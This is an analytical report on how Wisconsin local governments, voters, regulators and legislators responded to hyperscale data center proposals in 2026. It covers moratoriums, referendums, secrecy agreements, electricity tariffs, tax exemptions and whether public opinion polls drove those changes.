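At least 18 local governments had adopted data center moratoriums by late October 2026. Boardman Clark's *Wisconsin’s Local Government Response to Hyper Scale Data Centers* (2026) lists eight counties and four municipalities, with bans of six to eighteen months. WisPolitics' *Data center moratoriums on the rise* adds Manitowoc County, Westport, Baldwin and the town of Cassville. Wrightstown and Milwaukee bring the total to 18. Nine of the 18 are counties, or one in eight of the state's 72. Drew's *Zoning committee approves 12-month data center moratorium* (2026) reports that a Vilas County committee approved a 12-month ban and sent it to the full board for a vote on November 10.

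The table shows what led to some of these bans.

| Place | Date in 2026 | Length | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madison | January 13 | 1 year | Planners wanted time to study the options |
| Manitowoc County | April | at least 1 year | Several towns urged the county to act |
| Town of Cassville | April | 2 years | Residents objected to a $1 billion proposal |
| Dane County | June 4 | 18 months | The county wanted time to study large data centers |
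| Wrightstown | June 16 | until officials certified a local vote | Residents objected to a possible project |
| Oneida County | August 18 | 1 year | The county wanted time to write regulations |

Madison's council passed the state's first data center moratorium a month before the February survey, when Marquette's only published result was October's 55%. The rise to 70% therefore can't have prompted the moratorium.

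The later date of Dane County's moratorium is also misleading, because new legal advice explains the timing better than any poll does. The board's chair, Patrick Miles, wanted a moratorium in the fall of 2025 but dropped the idea when county lawyers said state law prohibited it. The law bars counties from adopting "development moratoriums", meaning bans on rezoning or on dividing land, according to WTAQ's *Why Wisconsin state law can complicate data center moratoriums for county governments* (2026). Manitowoc County then found wording that avoided the prohibition, and Dane County copied it. Dane County's version stops the county from accepting zoning permit applications or granting permits, according to WisBusiness' *Dane County Board* (2026).

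Many of the local governments that adopted moratoriums had no data center proposal to consider. Thoresen (2026) reported in *Oneida County passes one-year data center moratorium* that the county's vote was unanimous. Officials in such places weren't responding to the neighbors of a particular site, so their decisions are better evidence that a statewide change in opinion mattered. But they could also have learned from disputes elsewhere or from organizers. Blaine Halverson, who helped block a project in Menomonie, told WisPolitics that this was "the summer we organize and get as many moratoriums as possible".

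A moratorium isn't always a sign of opposition to data centers. Miles said that Dane County's advisory committee was trying to be "as agnostic as possible" about their value. An existing data center company, Data Holdings, supports Milwaukee's one-year pause, according to *This local data center backs Milwaukee's data center moratorium* (Morales, 2026). The length of a ban is also a poor measure of how strongly officials feel, because the main state law on municipal moratoriums allows 12 months and one extension of up to six months.

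### Wisconsin Rapids and Wrightstown

In Wisconsin Rapids, residents packed an auditorium on August 10 to object to a proposed data center. Martinez reports that nobody spoke in support and that the crowd included people in MAGA shirts and others in rainbow pins. Kaitlyn Federwitz, who co-founded a residents' group, told the planning commission to adopt a moratorium and use the time to write the strictest data center ordinance in the state. The next morning, Betti (2026) reported in *Wisconsin communities struggle with what to do about data center development proposals* that a city committee had approved a moratorium.

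The timing makes it very likely that residents' pressure mattered. But people who attend a hearing aren't a random sample, so the whole city may not have agreed with them. In Marquette's survey that month, 21% of Wisconsin voters said the benefits of data centers outweigh the costs, so 20 speakers chosen at random from the state's voters would have included about four supporters.

In June the trustees of Wrightstown, a village in northeast Wisconsin, put an advisory question on data centers on the August 11 ballot and unanimously paused new projects until officials certified the result, according to WVBO's *Wrightstown takes step to temporarily stop data center projects* (2026). Residents had learned that local leaders had held early talks with a data center developer. They suspected it was Cloverleaf Infrastructure, according to WTAQ's *Wrightstown residents to vote on data center referendum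 Tuesday* (2026). Cloverleaf arranged the land and power deals for the Mount Pleasant and Port Washington campuses.

Ballotpedia's title describes the question as whether to authorize municipal infrastructure and services for large-scale data center development. Schulz (2026) reports in *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* that 87% voted no. The trustees had tied their pause to this vote in advance, so opinion clearly affected what they did. They didn't need a statewide poll, because the vote measured opinion in their own village about a project that might be built there.

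The vote was more lopsided than Marquette's August result, in which 78% of voters said costs outweigh benefits. That could be because Wrightstown faced a real prospect of a data center, or because people who disliked the idea were more likely to vote. The village also asked a different question, about providing services rather than about costs and benefits.

### Votes on who decides

Voters in Port Washington and Janesville have passed binding referendums, but neither vote stopped a data center. In April, about two-thirds of Port Washington's voters chose to require a public vote on future tax incremental districts of more than $10 million. They were reacting to the $458 million district the city had already approved for Vantage, which the new rule did not affect.

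In November, 62.82% of Janesville's voters approved a similar rule, which now requires voter approval for any plan worth more than $450 million at the city's former General Motors plant site. A proposed data center on the site had already failed by then. Schulz reports that many residents thought the city had been slow to respond to their concerns about it.

These results measure support for local control more than dislike of data centers, because someone who would welcome a data center can still want a vote on it. The results do fit a national pattern, since voters favored limits on development in all but one of the 2026 US ballot measures on data centers. But such measures probably reach the ballot mostly where opponents are already well organized.

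Business groups sued to block Port Washington's measure. The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce argues that referendums add uncertainty and will send investment elsewhere, and that Janesville's site will now be harder to redevelop. The site already needs $30 million of environmental cleanup. The objection is fair because the rules cover every kind of development, so a large factory would need a vote too. The objection is stronger in Port Washington, where a $10 million threshold could include fairly ordinary projects.

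### Secrecy agreements

Anger about data centers is often about how officials handled them. Developers commonly ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which prevent them from revealing a project or the company behind it. In January 2026, Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* described such agreements in places including Beaver Dam. *New Democratic Leadership Eyes Wisconsin Data Center Regulations* (Kertscher, 2026) later reported that at least five communities had signed agreements, and that the state's economic development agency had signed at least five more. Some of the agreements hid proposals for more than a year.

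The Wisconsin Policy Forum, a nonpartisan think tank, notes that these agreements are common in economic development and that banning them could discourage investment. A company has good reasons to hide its plans from competitors and landowners who might raise their prices. State senator Mark Spreitzer would let companies protect trade secrets but not "hide the existence" of a data center. That distinction seems workable, though it wouldn't protect a company from rising land prices.

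Statewide polling can't have done much to create demand for a ban on secrecy agreements, because the list of drawbacks in Marquette's February poll didn't include secrecy. The pressure for a ban came mainly from local disputes and from reporters who obtained the agreements.

### Which projects stopped

Several proposals have failed or stalled since October 2025, while all three of the largest campuses are still under construction.

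| Project | Outcome | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Caledonia (Microsoft) | Microsoft withdrew in October 2025 | Microsoft cited community feedback |
| DeForest (QTS) | The village declared it "not feasible" in January 2026 | Residents had petitioned and protested |
| Menomonie | The council adopted restrictive zoning in January 2026 | Residents had campaigned against the project |
| Cassville | The developer went quiet in spring 2026 | The town had banned data centers and couldn't offer tax increment financing |
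| Mount Pleasant, Port Washington and Beaver Dam | Construction continues | Officials had approved the projects before the February survey |

Residents' pressure clearly mattered in the first three cases. In DeForest, village staff had been working with the data center developer QTS since March 2025, months before the public heard about the plan, according to Development Docket's *Wisconsin Communities Defeat Data Center Proposals* (2026). Residents then campaigned against the project, and both the project and the plan to annex land for it from the neighboring town of Vienna ended.

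The poll can't have caused these defeats. Microsoft withdrew before Marquette's first survey, and the DeForest and Menomonie decisions came before its second. The defeats may even have affected the poll results, if news of successful campaigns encouraged people elsewhere to object.

The effect in Cassville is harder to judge. The county's economic development director told WisPolitics that he hadn't heard from the developer for several weeks, after a discussion about the town's lack of tax increment financing. The town's two-year ban would have stopped the project on its own, but the lack of financing may also have mattered.

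Timing helped the surviving campuses withstand opposition. Mount Pleasant's board approved Microsoft's expansion in January 2026, while opposition was rising across the state. Port Washington kept supporting its project through months of protest. By the time opposition reached 70%, these communities had signed agreements and the companies had started building, so stopping would have been legally difficult and expensive.

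### State bills that failed

The legislature considered four major data center bills in its 2025–26 session and passed none. *The Data Center Reckoning Is Coming to Your State*, by Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advises developers, explains how far each bill got.

| Bill | Main provisions | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| AB 840 | Data centers pay their own energy costs and use on-site renewable power and closed-loop cooling | Passed the Assembly 53–44 and a Senate committee 3–2 |
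| AB 722 | Only data centers with at least 70% renewable power qualify for the tax exemption | Did not advance |
| AB 1036 | No agreements that hide data center projects from the public | Companion bill passed a Senate committee 4–1 |
| AB 1099 | No new data centers until the state adopts comprehensive standards | Did not advance |

Kertscher writes that none of the data center bills got a vote, but AB 840 passed the Assembly before dying without a vote in the full Senate. Environmental groups, utilities, labor unions and the data center industry all disliked the bill's requirement for on-site renewable power, for different reasons.

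Widespread public concern may have helped get these bills introduced, but none were enacted. People who agree that the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits can still disagree about what to do, and lawmakers can learn little about renewable power policy from a poll question on costs and benefits. Lawmakers also had little time to act after the February poll, because the legislature adjourned in the spring and won't return until January 2027.

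### Electricity rates

The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin set terms for We Energies' largest customers on April 24, 2026. The utility had applied in March 2025, before Marquette first asked about data centers. The commission's *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026) lists the main changes to the utility's plan.

| Term | We Energies' proposal | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
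| Smallest customer covered | 500 MW | 100 MW |
| Share of power plant costs the customer pays | As little as 75% under one option | 100% |
| Minimum initial contract | Less than 15 years | 15 years |

Under the 75% option, We Energies' other customers would have paid the remaining quarter, plus fuel costs, in return for revenue from selling spare power. The utility argued that even its original plan would save those customers $1.5 billion compared with charging data centers like ordinary factories, according to The Monroe Times' *Wis. regulators*. Consumer and environmental groups replied that households shouldn't bear any of the risk, and the commission largely agreed.

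The rule doesn't fully protect existing customers, because it covers power plants but not all the transmission lines. Commissioner Marcus Hawkins estimated that existing customers would pay $63 million for lines serving data centers by 2027 and close to $100 million by 2028. The commission has limited power over those charges because federal regulators oversee much of the transmission company's billing. It did require data centers to make a minimum payment for transmission, in case they use less power than expected.

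Hawkins gave direct evidence that public pressure affected this case. He said he doubted the companies would have moved as far as they had without the "large and loud engagement" on transmission costs. But he was crediting people who took part in the case, not a poll, and he was talking about transmission. The commission has to decide cases on the evidence presented, and consumer advocates had argued in detail that data centers should pay all their costs. It might well have adopted that rule even with little public attention.

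In July, the commission refused to reopen the case, leaving its strict credit and collateral rules in place (Clean Wisconsin, *State rejects bid to reopen AI data center tariff case*, 2026). In November, it gave We Energies a smaller general rate increase than the utility wanted and limited shareholders' returns (Kiefer, *We Energies customers face another rate hike*, 2026). Regulators often approve less than a utility requests, so the November decision alone is weak evidence that the commission was responding to the backlash.

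The April terms apply only to We Energies. According to Fredrikson (2026), Alliant's Wisconsin utility asked for a separate contract rate for large customers, and Madison Gas & Electric has proposed terms similar to We Energies' for data centers of at least 100 MW.

### The case for building

Supporters of data centers include unions, utilities, business groups and some local governments. The building trades want the construction work, and local governments want new property tax revenue. Washington County passed an advisory resolution in favor of using existing infrastructure to make large data centers easier to build.

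Utilities say that, with the right rates, large customers can pay for new equipment without raising other people's bills. That is possible in principle, and the April decision makes it more likely. However, utilities earn a return for their shareholders on every dollar they spend on new power plants, so they have reason to favor growth even when it is risky for customers.

Business groups disagree about moratoriums. Wade Goodsell of Wisconsin Manufacturers & Commerce told WisPolitics that a pause signals to companies that a community is "red tape" rather than "red carpet". Tricia Braun of the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition dislikes moratoriums but thinks it is reasonable for cities to take time to decide what they want. Her approach may serve the industry better, because secrecy and haste are among people's main complaints.

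The argument over the sales tax exemption is mostly about what companies would have done without it. The Legislative Fiscal Bureau, the legislature's nonpartisan budget office, estimates that the state will forgo $1.5 billion on construction between 2024 and 2028 and then $369 million a year on operations, according to WisBusiness' *Dem legislative leaders plan new guardrails on data centers* (2026). (The subheading of Walters (2026), in *How The Tax Break for Data Centers Was Passed*, describes a "$1.9 billion annual handout", which seems to add the two figures together and treat the total as yearly.)

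If the three largest campuses account for all of the $369 million, the exemption will cost nearly $200,000 a year for each of their roughly 1,900 permanent jobs. That looks very expensive, but the state loses this money only if the companies would have built in Wisconsin without the exemption. Most states offer a similar one, so the companies might have built elsewhere, and Wisconsin would then have missed out on the construction work and property taxes too. The Cassville case is one small sign that incentives can affect where companies build, but it doesn't show that the state needs to offer this much.

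### Plans for 2027

Democrats will control the governor's office and both houses of the legislature in January. They are most likely to agree on limiting secrecy agreements. Governor-elect David Crowley and Dianne Hesselbein, the incoming Senate majority leader, support a ban, and the previous bill also had Republican support. Greta Neubauer, the incoming Assembly speaker, has not taken a public position.

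Repeal of the sales tax exemption is less certain. Neubauer says lawmakers "need to look at" it, and Hesselbein wants to consult her caucus first. If a repeal didn't cover campuses already under construction, the state would probably recover little of the $1.5 billion.

Crowley's position changed during the campaign. In July he said he would like the exemption repealed, but in August he suggested that data centers could earn a tax break by using only renewable energy and not raising other customers' rates. By late October he was open to signing a repeal and said he had heard about the issue "all across the entire state". He had also called for a pause on projects while the state studied their environmental effects, according to The Madison Focal's *Wisconsin data center review prompts Crowley to urge temporary halt to projects* (2026). That study came from the settlement of a Sierra Club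 lawsuit over permits in Port Washington.

Public opinion may well have pushed Crowley toward repeal, but polls were only one way he could have learned what voters thought. He was also meeting voters, and his opponent was attacking him on the subject. WisBusiness reports that campaigns and their allies spent more than $29.2 million on Wisconsin ads that mentioned data centers.

Spreitzer, who will be president of the Senate, links statewide opinion to policy most explicitly. He argues that the state shouldn't offer tax breaks for something so unpopular: "If people don't want the thing, stop incentivizing it." WisBusiness reported in November that Marquette's latest figure for opposition was 76%, which could come from either the July or the October survey.

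Opinion has had much less effect on proposals for a statewide moratorium. In August, 83% of Democrats favored a ban of at least a year, yet neither Hesselbein nor Neubauer supports one. Unions that usually back Democrats want the projects to continue, and Neubauer's district includes Microsoft's campus. The leaders instead plan to start from AB 722, which would let construction go on but require companies to meet renewable energy and labor standards to get the tax exemption. If lawmakers repeal the exemption, they will need another way to enforce those standards.
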